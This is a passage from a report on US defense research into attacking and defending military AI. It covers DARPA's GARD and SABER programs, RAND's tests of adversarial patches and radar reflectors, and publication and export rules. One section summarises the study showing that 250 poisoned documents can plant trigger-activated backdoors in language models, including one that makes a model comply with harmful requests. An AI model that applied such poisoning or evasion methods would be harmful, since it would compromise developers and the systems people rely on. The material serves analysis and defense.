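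The Robotics Research Center at West Point, the US Army's academy, is working with the contractor Concurrent Technologies to build a tool that runs model-stealing attacks. ExecutiveBiz describes it as a series of programs that use these attacks to find out which model designs and training methods leak the most. The tool will also test safeguards, such as adversarial training and differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any single item in its training data. DARPA's GARD program had excluded data theft and privacy, so the West Point tool addresses problems that GARD did not.

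The partners assembled the tool from code that Concurrent Technologies had written for earlier projects, and researchers can rearrange it for new experiments. A contractor's old code is therefore another route between programs, one that outsiders can hardly see. ExecutiveBiz bases its account on the company's announcement and doesn't indicate whether the partners will release the code. It reports no test results, so the tool's value is still unproven.

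### Ideas without code

Papers can influence a military program even when nobody reuses their software. DARPA's *Future Program* (2025), the January 2025 notice that announced SABER, cites four preprints to argue for testing battlefield AI with an AI red team. DARPA cites the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues as evidence that an attacker who controls a model's input can manipulate the model. It cites the other three on data poisoning (April 2018), physical patches that help an object evade recognition (April 2021), and model stealing (November 2024).

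DARPA used the papers to show that the attacks were possible in principle, then argued that researchers had tried them only in simulations or in far more controlled conditions than a battlefield. It knew of no one testing deployed military AI for these weaknesses, so the real risk was unknown. These gaps in the published research helped to justify a new program. DARPA also planned to pay contractors to survey and select the best available techniques, so reading the open literature was part of the work.

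Poisoning research may depend on this route more than evasion research does, because public tools offer little support for poisoning. Owotogbe and colleagues found that evasion made up 89.1% of the attacks that the tools in their sample support. The best-known recent poisoning result was released without software.

### The 250-document study

Language models learn from large collections of web pages, and anyone can publish a web page. Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption they should be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers were mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute,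 a British research center. They acknowledge support from the UK government and publicly funded computers, and name no defense agency.

The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of ordinary text. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for 72 models in all.

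Each poisoned document taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. The researchers then gave the trained models 300 ordinary prompts, with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of the answers. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Without the trigger, the models still wrote normally.

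The numbers show how far this is from the earlier assumption. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share was therefore

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%.

An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The pattern also held for other backdoors. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. They also tested fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on chosen examples of good behavior. In these tests, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000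 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These results don't show that an attacker could do this to a commercial model. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic's account of the study calls it unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for larger models. Anthropic also notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant more harmful behavior, such as writing insecure code, than gibberish. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive the full training that turns a model into an assistant, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German one. They also put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker must first get a developer to collect them. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle to an attack, and it was one reason the company published the result,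 which it expected to help defenders more than attackers. The researchers withheld any code or data that might make such attacks easier.

The study still reached a defense audience through ExecutiveGov, a trade site that used it to promote the Defense R&D Summit of February 2027. Defense officials and industry are to discuss there how adversaries could manipulate the data behind military AI. The article connects the study to GenAI.mil, the platform through which the Pentagon is adopting commercial language models. The connection is fair, because such models learn partly from public text. But the article claims that 250 documents posted online are enough to plant a backdoor in a language model "of any size". The study tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and its researchers posted nothing online. The article quotes Anthropic's remark that creating 250 documents is trivial but leaves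 out the company's doubts about larger models.

Conference advertising isn't evidence of what Pentagon specialists believe, and many of them will have read the paper. Still, people can easily leave out a finding's conditions when they repeat it. Software is harder to exaggerate because a tester who runs one of ART's attacks on a Pentagon model gets a result for that model.

### What stays behind

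Software libraries and concepts move easily into military programs because they contain nothing about any particular military system. HEART supplies the attacks and measurements, and the tester supplies the model and images, so the sensitive parts can stay on the Pentagon's own computers.

Test data is shared mainly when someone has made it for publication, as GARD's researchers did with APRICOT. Military images may be classified, and publishing them also makes them less useful for testing. Once they are public, developers can train on them, and a good score no longer shows that a model can handle images it hasn't seen. CDAO advises testers to save some data for later, warning that they will almost certainly get the division between training and test data wrong the first time.

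Sensor models calculate what a given camera or other sensor would record. Kitware has published software that uses them, so the method is available to anyone. But to imitate a specific military camera, a tester needs that camera's characteristics, which an opponent could use to work out at what distance it can recognize a vehicle. The Pentagon has an obvious reason to keep such figures secret, though CDAO's slides don't describe how it handles them. The slides list a lack of tools for "operationally-realistic conditions" among CDAO's key problems, and by then ART had been public for more than five years.

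## What must change before a published attack works on a military system?

A researcher who publishes an attack has usually controlled almost everything about the test, including which model to attack, what input it receives, and whether anyone updates it. An opponent attacking a fielded military system has little of this control and must learn something about a secret model, then put an altered object or signal where the system's sensors will pick it up. The alteration has to work at whatever distance and angle, and in whatever light, the sensors detect it. It also has to fool the other sensors, keep working after the owner retrains the model, and get past whoever supervises the system.

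DARPA's solicitation for SABER, its program for testing battlefield AI, describes the success rates in earlier research as an upper bound and calls it an open question whether attacks would reach those rates in the field. Treating the rates as an upper bound is reasonable for any one published attack, but an opponent who also breaks into the system or invents a better attack could do more damage than the earlier research suggests.

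In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation tried to measure part of the gap. They imagined US forces searching for a valuable enemy target with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. AI sorts the data because people have time to review only a little of it, and the enemy wants the AI to miss the target. In most tests the researchers gave the enemy the best possible conditions, such as full knowledge of the model, but they still concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. They left out decoys and attacks delivered by hacking, so their conclusion doesn't cover the fake guns that fooled the Blue side at Zhurihe.

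### Access to the model

Researchers often attack a model whose weights they already have. DARPA complains that most earlier work leaves out how an attacker would get those weights. An opponent without them has to attack a substitute model.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much worse this makes the attack. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cars, ships and dogs. It classified 73% of ordinary images correctly. They then attacked it with Goodfellow and colleagues' method, varying what the attacker knew.

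| What the attacker had | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The network's design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so even the least informed attacker did nearly as much damage as possible. The researchers call this last case black-box, but it is hidden-box as this report uses the term, because the attacker never queried the target. When the attacker trained its stand-in model on images blurred to imitate a different camera, the target's accuracy under attack rose only to 20%.

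Secrecy appears to have given almost no protection in this test, but the test probably made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The researchers suspect that the images in CIFAR-10 are so alike that any stand-in ends up close to the original. An army that has to collect its own pictures and guess what a foreign model learned from would probably get a worse match. The results don't show how much secrecy would protect a particular military system, and the researchers recommend that the Pentagon run similar tests on the models it uses.

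The defenses the researchers tried had serious drawbacks. An owner could keep spare models and switch to one after a theft, so the thief would have the wrong weights. But when the researchers divided the training data among three models, accuracy under the hidden-box attack fell to between 10% and 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. Scrambling the pixels before the model received them weakened the attacks considerably but also reduced ordinary accuracy by 20 percent.

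### Control of the input

All of those attacks altered the image file. A fielded model gets its images from its own sensor, so an opponent would have to break into the sensor, the network or the computer to change the pixels. Zhang and colleagues point out that an intruder with that much access could also launch more destructive attacks. They therefore assumed the enemy would change physical things, such as a vehicle's surface or a radio signal, even where they simulated the change on a computer.

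DARPA's slides for SABER's bidders mark eight places where an opponent could interfere with the AI of a drone with several sensors, and only one of them is a patch or trigger placed in the scenery. The opponent could also alter the surroundings that the drone photographs for later training, manipulate a sensor directly, corrupt the data on its way to storage, or tamper with the stored model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, criticizes earlier work as "overly focused on the model." He says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers haven't fully explored how an adversary could combine different methods of attack.

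Whether RAND or DARPA has the better starting point depends on what an intruder wants. An intruder who only wants to stop a drone can probably find a simpler way than attacking its AI. But a drone that stops working alerts its owner, so an intruder who wants it to keep flying and ignore certain vehicles has a good reason to tamper with the AI.

### Distance, angle and light

A researcher testing a printed patch can choose the camera, the distance and the lighting, but in the field the enemy owns the camera and decides where it goes. DARPA lists weather, glare, ambient light and the angle to the sensor among the things that could weaken a patch that works well in a laboratory.

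Zhang and colleagues computed patches with full knowledge of the three object detectors they meant to fool, and designed one patch to tolerate changes in scale. They printed the patches, attached some to a Jeep Wrangler, and laid others along its route on a remote property with dense foliage and open high desert. A photographer filmed the Jeep with a drone from heights of up to 400 feet.

On a computer, the patches cut detection to nearly zero for all three detectors. On the real Jeep, their effect depended heavily on the drone's altitude. At 100 feet, two of the detectors split the Jeep into two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. With the same lens pointing straight down, a Jeep fills about a sixteenth as many pixels from 400 feet as from 100. A vehicle's outline can survive that loss of detail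 better than a patch's pattern can.

Military aircraft may watch from much farther away. In the researchers' example, an aircraft flies at 25,000 feet, about 250 kilometers from the target. They estimate that a patch would plausibly have to be at least the size of a football field to work at such distances. A patch that large might suit a fixed site but not a truck.

They also argue that a moving vehicle would give itself away even with an excellent patch. Suppose the patch works in 99% of video frames, at 30 frames per second. The detector then finds the vehicle in 0.3 frames per second on average, or

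1 ÷ (30 × 0.01) = 3.3 seconds

between detections, which is often enough to track it. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, as the researchers acknowledge, and neighboring frames are nearly identical. If the detector's result instead stayed the same for a whole second at a time, the average wait would be 100 seconds. At 40 kilometers an hour, the vehicle would travel about 1.1 kilometers between detections, compared with 37 meters on the original assumption. A tracker would have a much harder job.

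The Jeep test is weaker evidence than its realism suggests. None of the detectors had a category for Jeeps, two were unsuited to desert, and one often labeled the Jeep a building. The researchers used a patch method from 2019, so newer patches might work from greater heights. They also describe the physical results by altitude, without a success rate to compare with the digital one. But even though the attacker had full knowledge of the detectors, the patches failed at heights that a cheap drone can easily reach.

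A target's movement affects how hard it is to attack. DARPA notes that ground vehicles follow predictable paths, so an attacker can guess where to put a patch. A drone can approach from any direction, and it depends on ambient light, which changes through the day.

### Several sensors at once

Most published attacks target one model that takes one type of data. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues described existing adversarial attacks as limited to one type of sensor. A military system may compare data from a camera, a thermal imager and a radar, and a pattern that confuses the camera does not affect the radar.

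An attacker could use a different method against each sensor, so the researchers tested radar separately. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from reflected pulses and works at night. The researchers simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send a radar signal straight back and appear as bright spots. Adding a reflector one foot wide to the center of each vehicle in a set of radar images cut the detector's average precision from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Even well-placed reflectors would hide a vehicle poorly, because bright spots in radar images usually mean man-made objects and might prompt the radar's owner to send a camera for a closer look.

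The researchers then turned to intercepted speech, where the enemy wants to keep software from recognizing who is talking. On recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers, the software named the right person 82% of the time. An adversarial attack that adds faint, carefully computed noise reduced this to 70%. Cruder methods reduced it further, to 56% with plain static and to 32% with a lower sampling rate, which removes information from the recording.

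Carlini and Wagner designed their adversarial attack to fool transcription software. It succeeded every time when the altered file was fed directly to the software, but it failed when the file was played into a microphone and sent by radio. The radio link also added so much static that the software couldn't transcribe the unaltered recordings properly, so an enemy using such a link might not need an attack to prevent accurate transcription.

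Published attacks on speech may be closer to military use than attacks on overhead cameras. Zhang and colleagues cite FAKEBOB, a method that needs only to query its target and that fooled voice recognition in 70% to 100% of tests over the air. But researchers typically run such tests in quiet rooms, with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

Having several sensors helps only if the software combines them well. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) killed a pedestrian walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. During the last 5.6 seconds, the software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded the record of her movements each time, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. According to researchers' reading of the accident report, two of the three sensor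 systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have failed too.

One recommendation is software that keeps following an object even when its label changes. The Uber car failed without being attacked, so an opponent could defeat a badly designed system by confusing only some of its sensors.

### Retraining

Researchers usually test an attack against a fixed model, but an army can retrain its model once it has examples of the attack. After Zhang and colleagues retrained their radar detector, its average precision on vehicles with reflectors rose from 32% to 56%, almost its original level. They expect an attack to work only once against an owner who discovers it. This may be too optimistic, because the enemy can change the attack too. The retrained detector faced the same reflector in the same place, and the researchers didn't test larger reflectors that could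 cover a vehicle completely.

The owner also has to notice the attack. An attack that hides a vehicle sets off no alarm, so it could keep working for a long time. Decoys are easier to discover, because someone eventually looks closely or fires and finds nothing, and every false detection can then become a training example. The researchers estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks and distributing new software takes hours. They don't estimate how long it takes to discover the attack, which depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. They compare this to the contest over radar in the Second World War, when it mattered how fast each side noticed that the enemy had defeated one of its devices and how fast it replaced that device.

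Regular retraining also gives the enemy a chance to poison the next model, as with the red stars in the Army Cyber Institute's example.

### The person supervising

Researchers usually count an attack as successful when the model gives a wrong answer. In the field, a person may overrule that answer, but this protects against some attacks much better than others. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, people check the targets that the AI reports, so they can reject a decoy but are not shown a vehicle that the AI missed. People therefore won't review a target that an attack has hidden unless another sensor detects it and the disagreement prompts a check.

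The researchers also note that large numbers of false detections would give supervisors so much to check that the army would have to ignore the AI altogether.

Human review limits the methods an attacker can use, since anyone who looked at the footage would notice a painted pattern the size of a football field. But this only applies to footage that someone checks, and the army in the scenario uses AI because people can't look at most of the data.

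### SABER's exercises

Through its SABER program, DARPA is trying to have a red team test attacks under most of these conditions. The program's web page, *SABER*, describes the targets as autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that companies had been moving ahead with red teams for language models but were not focusing on the older kinds of machine learning built into battlefield systems.

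DARPA has contractors develop the attack techniques and another contractor combine them into one toolkit. A government team, which may include national laboratories and university research centers, plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. "Blue" teams supply existing vehicles and drones. The attacks can use physical objects, adversarial machine learning, hacking, and electronic warfare (jamming or manipulating signals). According to DARPA's slides, nobody had yet combined all of these against military AI.

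The program has two nine-month exercises, each with week-long experiments in months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle driving to a destination. DARPA expects the vehicle to have cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, lidar and radar. In the second, the red team tries to make rotary-wing drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. The drones will probably have only cameras and thermal imagers, so the red team has fewer sensors to fool.

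DARPA won't give the red team advance access to the systems, including passwords, model weights or sensors with backdoors already installed. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), however, the red team will get general information about each system and possibly a substitute system to practice on, and the experiments will compare access levels from white-box to hidden-box. This comparison could show how much an opponent is hindered by not knowing a real military model, which RAND's CIFAR-10 test couldn't show.

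The answers to bidders also cover the other conditions. The red team has to consider effects on several sensors, and DARPA will experiment with how stealthy the attacks are. The exercises include poisoned data, but DARPA doesn't guarantee that the blue teams will retrain on it. The results will also depend on the decisions of a human "on the loop," who supervises the system and can step in. The program doesn't include improving the blue teams' defenses, though the red team will share what it learns with them.

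The first experiment in each exercise uses only existing tools, which gives DARPA a baseline for testing its hypothesis that a red team with the latest techniques assesses these systems better than a team without them. But by month nine the red team will also know the vehicle much better than it did in month one, so some of the improvement could come from familiarity.

### How SABER scores an attack

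DARPA's measure is called AI Red Team Effectiveness, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1 ÷ (aP + bT + cC).

P is the share of the system's normal performance that remains under attack. If a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometers an hour and an attack slows it to 8, P is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4. T and C are the time and cost of generating and delivering the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights a, b and c add up to 1 and show how much each factor matters. The weighted sum of P, T and C is the denominator, so a higher score means a better attack. The lowest possible score is 1, for an attack that takes the maximum time and money and does not reduce performance.

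The weights can decide which attack looks better. Take two attacks with invented numbers. One is strong but slow, with P = 0.4, T = 0.8 and C = 0.6. The other is weak but cheap, with P = 0.6, T = 0.2 and C = 0.2. If the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the strong attack scores

1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 1 ÷ 0.55 = 1.82.

The same calculation with other weights reverses the order:

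| Attack (invented numbers) | Score with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Score with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong but slow | 1.82 | 2.17 |
| Weak but cheap | 2.50 | 1.92 |

A commander might prefer a quick, low-cost attack when it is needed that afternoon, and a stronger one when there are months to prepare for a single important target. DARPA designed the measure to allow for this and may change the weights between the two exercises. It will also use each exercise's baseline results to decide how to scale time and cost, so scores from the drone and ground-vehicle exercises won't be directly comparable.

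DARPA wants ARTE to be 10% above the baseline in month three of each exercise, 20% above in month six and 40% above in month nine. A red team could meet these targets without doing any more damage. In the invented example, suppose the team halves the time and cost of the strong attack, so that T is 0.4 and C is 0.3, while P stays at 0.4. With the first set of weights, the score rises from 1.82 to 2.67, or 47%. That would be useful, since a faster and cheaper attack is more dangerous. But a reader told that SABER had met its final target would need to see P separately to know how well the attacks worked.

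The slides for bidders also muddle the definition of P for the drone exercise. The solicitation divides the drones' success rate under attack by their normal success rate, but the slides' chart divides their failure rate under attack by their normal success rate. Suppose drones normally complete 80% of their missions and an attack reduces this to 20%. The solicitation's formula gives a P of 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25, which correctly indicates a strong attack, while the chart's gives 80 ÷ 80 = 1, as if the attack had done nothing. DARPA presumably means the solicitation's version.

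### Contracts and schedule

DARPA began awarding the contracts in early 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports awards of $3.9 million to BAE Systems and $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin, both announced in February. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. Kitware, which also makes testing tools for JATIC, will lead work on physical-world attacks and take part in field tests. Its team includes Scientific Systems Company, which specializes in autonomous systems.

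The three contracts total $12.6 million. DARPA had planned several awards for attack techniques and one for the toolkit, but the announcements don't make clear who will build the toolkit.

DARPA told bidders to plan for a start in early November 2025. The solicitation allows four months of preparation before the ground-vehicle exercise. If the program instead started with the February contracts, the first experiment would have fallen around June 2026, and the drone exercise would end in late 2027. DARPA doesn't seem to have published any results, and contractors need its approval before they submit a paper.

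## When does the research stop being public?

For most US defense research, the funding agency decides before the work starts whether a project counts as fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Researchers on these projects can publish without asking, while those on other projects need approval for each paper. They may also have to protect some files as controlled unclassified information (CUI), which isn't secret but which they may not freely release, and keep other results secret.

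### The 1985 directive

The rule dates from the Cold War, when US officials worried that the Eastern Bloc was acquiring American technology for military use, some of it from universities. In 1982 the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study concluded that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

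The Reagan administration built on that finding in the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189. It separates fundamental research from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results companies and governments ordinarily restrict. The products of fundamental research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." An agency that needs to control them for national security has to classify them, and it must decide whether to do so before it awards the money, though it can also review the award later. It may not otherwise restrict how researchers conduct or report the work unless a statute allows it.

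The directive doesn't single out research on attacks, so a study of how to fool an image classifier gets the same protection as a study of magnetism. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early commentary, welcomed the directive but argued that its text and the memorandum sent with it to Cabinet officers left the administration a loophole for renewed control. The definition of protected research also depends on whether people ordinarily publish the results, so an agency can place a project outside it by planning from the start to limit publication. The agency can then restrict the work without classifying it.

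### The sponsor's decision

DARPA asked bidders for GARD to state whether they believed their research was fundamental, but it kept sole discretion over the terms of each award. If it selected a proposal that went beyond fundamental research, it would either work with the team to change the plan or require the team to accept restrictions.

DARPA's test for restricting research is whether it has "a high likelihood of disclosing performance characteristics of military systems," or of manufacturing technologies that are unique and critical to defense. DARPA applied this test to both GARD and SABER and reached opposite answers. GARD avoided military systems, so its teams had few military secrets to reveal, while SABER's teams attack real vehicles and drones.

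The SABER call gives two possible grounds for restricting publication without specifying which applies. DARPA expected either that teams doing fundamental research could not meet the program's goals, or that the work would probably reveal the performance of military systems. These grounds would justify different limits, because research can be too applied to count as fundamental without being dangerous to publish.

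### The disclosure clause

The decision takes effect through the contract. DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the federal procurement rules, has a standard clause on releasing information. Under DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a contractor may not release any unclassified information about the contract, or about any related program, to anyone outside its own organization. There are three exceptions:

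- The contracting officer, the official who handles the contract for the government, has approved the release in writing.
- The information was already public.
- The contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research.

The last exception applies only if the project involves no covered defense information, which is roughly the CUI that a contractor handles for the Pentagon, and the agency has negotiated the scope of the work with both the contractor and the researchers. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) ties the determination to NSDD-189.

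Under NSDD-189, fundamental research is open unless an agency classifies it. The clause instead keeps everything inside the contractor's organization until an exception applies, and even a professor who is sure that her work is fundamental needs the contracting officer to agree in writing. The Department of Defense (2013) rewrote the clause to deal with fundamental research. It had proposed the change two years earlier in a larger package on safeguarding unclassified information, then issued it separately.

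Suppose a SABER contractor surveys published attacks to find the best ones for the program. Its staff can discuss the papers describing those attacks, which are already public, but they can't disclose which attacks the program chose or how well they worked, because that is information about the contract.

The wording may have changed for newer contracts. The Department of War's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* lists a February 2026 revision of the part of DFARS that governs when the clause applies. (The Department of War is what the Pentagon has called itself since September 2025.)

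### Controlled unclassified information

A contractor that holds controlled unclassified information (CUI) for the Pentagon must secure its computers to a NIST standard, Special Publication 800-171. This is a burden for a university department, where research groups often share servers and visiting students come and go.

GARD's contracts could include the safeguarding clause, but DARPA told bidders that it wouldn't apply to fundamental research. If part of the work stopped being fundamental during the project, the clause would apply to that part from then on. A team that began with public photographs and later received restricted sensor data could therefore have needed new computers as well as permission to publish.

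The Pentagon has been rewriting these rules. The Department of War's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* moves the safeguarding requirements to a new part of DFARS, where they still cover subcontractors and require them to report cyber incidents. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the next phase of its program for certifying contractors' compliance. Contractors must still meet the NIST standard, and Pentagon offices may ask them to assess themselves (Department of War, 2026). A university that takes on CUI still has to pay for the security, even if it needs less outside verification for now.

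### The classification guide

A security classification guide lists which facts about a program are classified, and at what level, so that everyone working on it marks documents the same way. SABER has a guide, which is itself CUI.

DARPA urged bidders to read the guide before drafting even a short abstract. To get it, an organization had to submit a computer-security score or a certification assessment. A lead contractor had to check that a subcontractor's computers met the CUI rules before passing on the guide. Abstracts and requests for the guide were due at the same hour on March 31, 2025, 19 days after the call appeared. When one bidder asked when classified work would begin, DARPA told the bidder to request the guide.

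An outsider therefore can't learn what kinds of finding SABER treats as secret. This is sensible, because a list of a vehicle's secret properties would tell an opponent where to look. DARPA expects work at the unclassified, CUI and Secret levels. Secret is the middle level of US classification, and DARPA put techniques classified above it out of scope. Bidders who weren't sure whether their own material was classified had to mark it as awaiting a decision and protect it as though it were.

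The guide doesn't bind researchers outside the program. US classification rules apply to information the government owns, produces or controls. A civilian researcher who independently finds a weakness in a commercial drone can ordinarily publish it, while a SABER contractor who finds the same weakness in a similar military drone may have to keep it secret.

### GARD and SABER side by side

| | GARD (2019) | SABER (2025) |
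|---|---|---|
| Type of research | DARPA expected fundamental research | DARPA declared the program non-fundamental |
| Papers | No limits anticipated on fundamental research | DARPA must approve each paper before submission |
| Who may take part | Foreign organizations and individuals too, within security and export law | US organizations, with a cleared US citizen as lead investigator |
| Security levels | Safeguarding rules for CUI did not apply to fundamental work | Unclassified, CUI and Secret |
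| Classification guide | Not part of the fundamental-research terms | Available on request to eligible US organizations, as CUI |
| Form of award | Contracts, grants, cooperative agreements or other transactions | Contracts or other transactions |
| Attacks | Published attacks only | New attacks welcome |

("Other transactions" are agreements that DARPA can negotiate outside most procurement rules.)

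The two programs involve many of the same techniques. GARD's defenders worked against physical patches and poisoned data, and SABER's red team can use both. The programs differ in target and purpose, so a researcher can't tell from the name of an attack whether a defense agency would let her publish on it.

GARD and SABER also treat subcontractors differently. The GARD call let a university subcontractor do fundamental research and publish freely while the lead contractor did restricted research, as long as the lead contractor explained why the university's share qualified as fundamental. When a SABER bidder asked whether university subcontractors could have the same arrangement, DARPA replied that any publication would need its review and approval, because the program as a whole is non-fundamental.

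### What a university team can do in SABER

Few university departments could lead a SABER contract. The lead organization needs at least three managers who are US citizens with Secret clearances, plus enough cleared technical staff. It must also have a plan for having approved Secret facilities and show that it can get a computer system accredited for Secret work, both within 90 days of the award. DARPA later gave a bidder a stricter requirement, that the lead contractor be able to store Secret data before the award. Some universities run separate research centers that already do secret work for the government, but DARPA strongly discouraged these centers from bidding because they may serve on the government team that carries out the attacks.

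That leaves most campus researchers with a subcontract. A hypothetical group might consist of a professor who is a US citizen with a Secret clearance, a student who is a citizen without a clearance, a student who is a permanent resident, and a foreign student on an ordinary visa.

The professor can take part in everything, including the exercises. The student who is a citizen can't attend the exercises, which require a clearance, but may be able to do unclassified research where the guide permits it. The permanent resident can participate "in some capacity," in DARPA's words, but not in anything classified or CUI. The student on a visa can't take part, because DARPA would accept foreign students only if they are "U.S. persons," a legal category that includes permanent residents but not ordinary visa holders.

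DARPA's call bars non-US individuals outright, which, taken literally, would exclude permanent residents too. Its answers to bidders are less strict, and a university would be wise to get that version into its subcontract.

The students who remain might have plenty to do, because DARPA said a good amount of the research could probably take place in unclassified settings between the exercises. But the call anticipates that contractors will need permission to publish "any information or results relative to the program," including unclassified work. A student who develops a better way to print patches would therefore need DARPA's approval before sending the paper to a conference. She could miss the deadline if the review is slow, or lose a thesis chapter if DARPA refuses.

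The eligibility rules also exclude some researchers whom US agencies have funded before, such as the Tübingen researchers IARPA supported. Fundamental research also has limits on foreign partners, but they are narrower. Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026) reports that Congress has barred the Pentagon from funding universities' fundamental research with academic institutions on an official list of security concerns.

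### Export controls

US export law can cover adversarial machine learning, but most civilian work is exempt because it is meant to be published. The rules on dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses) treat sharing know-how with a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* explains that the rules exempt technology that comes out of fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Under that exemption, a university can generally work even with nationals of countries of concern if the researchers have not accepted restrictions for national security or proprietary reasons.

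A university that agrees to let DARPA approve its SABER papers has accepted a restriction and may lose the export exemption for that work. A professor might then need a license to explain a SABER technique to a foreign student from another project, depending on the technology, the student's nationality and institution, and what the student would use it for. Ordinary machine learning code may not need a license.

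A stricter set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, covers technical data about weapons and other military equipment. They have a similar exemption for university research, and a university also loses it by accepting limits on publication. A general method for computing adversarial examples is unlikely to count as such data, but measurements of how a particular military vehicle's sensors fail might well count.

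The best-known prosecution of an academic under the arms rules is that of J. Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor who worked on plasma devices for drones under an Air Force contract. He gave two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, access to restricted data. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The case did not involve machine learning, but its circumstances were close to those of a SABER subcontract.

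### Secrecy orders on inventions

The government can also keep an invention secret when its inventor applies for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defense agencies may inspect patent applications. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. An order can cover an invention that no agency funded, and the inventor may claim compensation.

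The act makes no exception for software or AI, so an order could cover a new attack or defense. In practice, the act has little effect on this field because researchers don't seek patents for much of their work. They post a paper and often the code, and an order can't do much once a method is public. Companies that sell testing products, or contractors who patent what they develop for the military, are more exposed. Outsiders would have trouble counting such cases, since an order keeps the application out of public view.

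### The British rules

Britain's export rules exempt information already in the public domain and "basic scientific research," which they limit to work done mainly to gain knowledge and not aimed primarily at a practical goal. The research exemption would cover a study of why neural networks make errors, but probably not a patch designed to defeat one type of detector. The American definition includes applied research, so it could cover the patch if the researchers meant to publish.

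In Britain, the Export Control Act 2002 forbids ministers to use export orders to regulate publication, or communication in the ordinary course of scientific research, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than needed. Parliament would have to change the law to remove that protection, whereas a president could withdraw NSDD-189, a directive still in force after more than 40 years, without asking Congress. The two countries' rules on inventions are more alike, since the Patents Act 1977 lets the British patent office prohibit publication on security grounds.

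### The reason for secrecy and its cost

DARPA's reason is strongest for a result about a particular system, such as the finding that a certain patch stops a certain vehicle at a certain distance. An opponent without that result has to guess which attack will work and may find out only in battle.

RAND's small experiment suggests that hiding a military model's weights does little to protect it. If that is right, the argument becomes stronger. An opponent could build a plausible attack without the weights, but would not know whether it works at a distance, in varying weather and against several sensors. SABER's exercises are meant to measure that, so their results may be more useful to an enemy than the model.

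Civilian security researchers handle a similar problem by telling the maker about a flaw, waiting for a fix and then publishing. That works less well here because SABER doesn't include fixing the flaws its red team finds. Without a general defense, a weakness could remain usable for years, and the system's owner would have good reason to keep it secret for that long.

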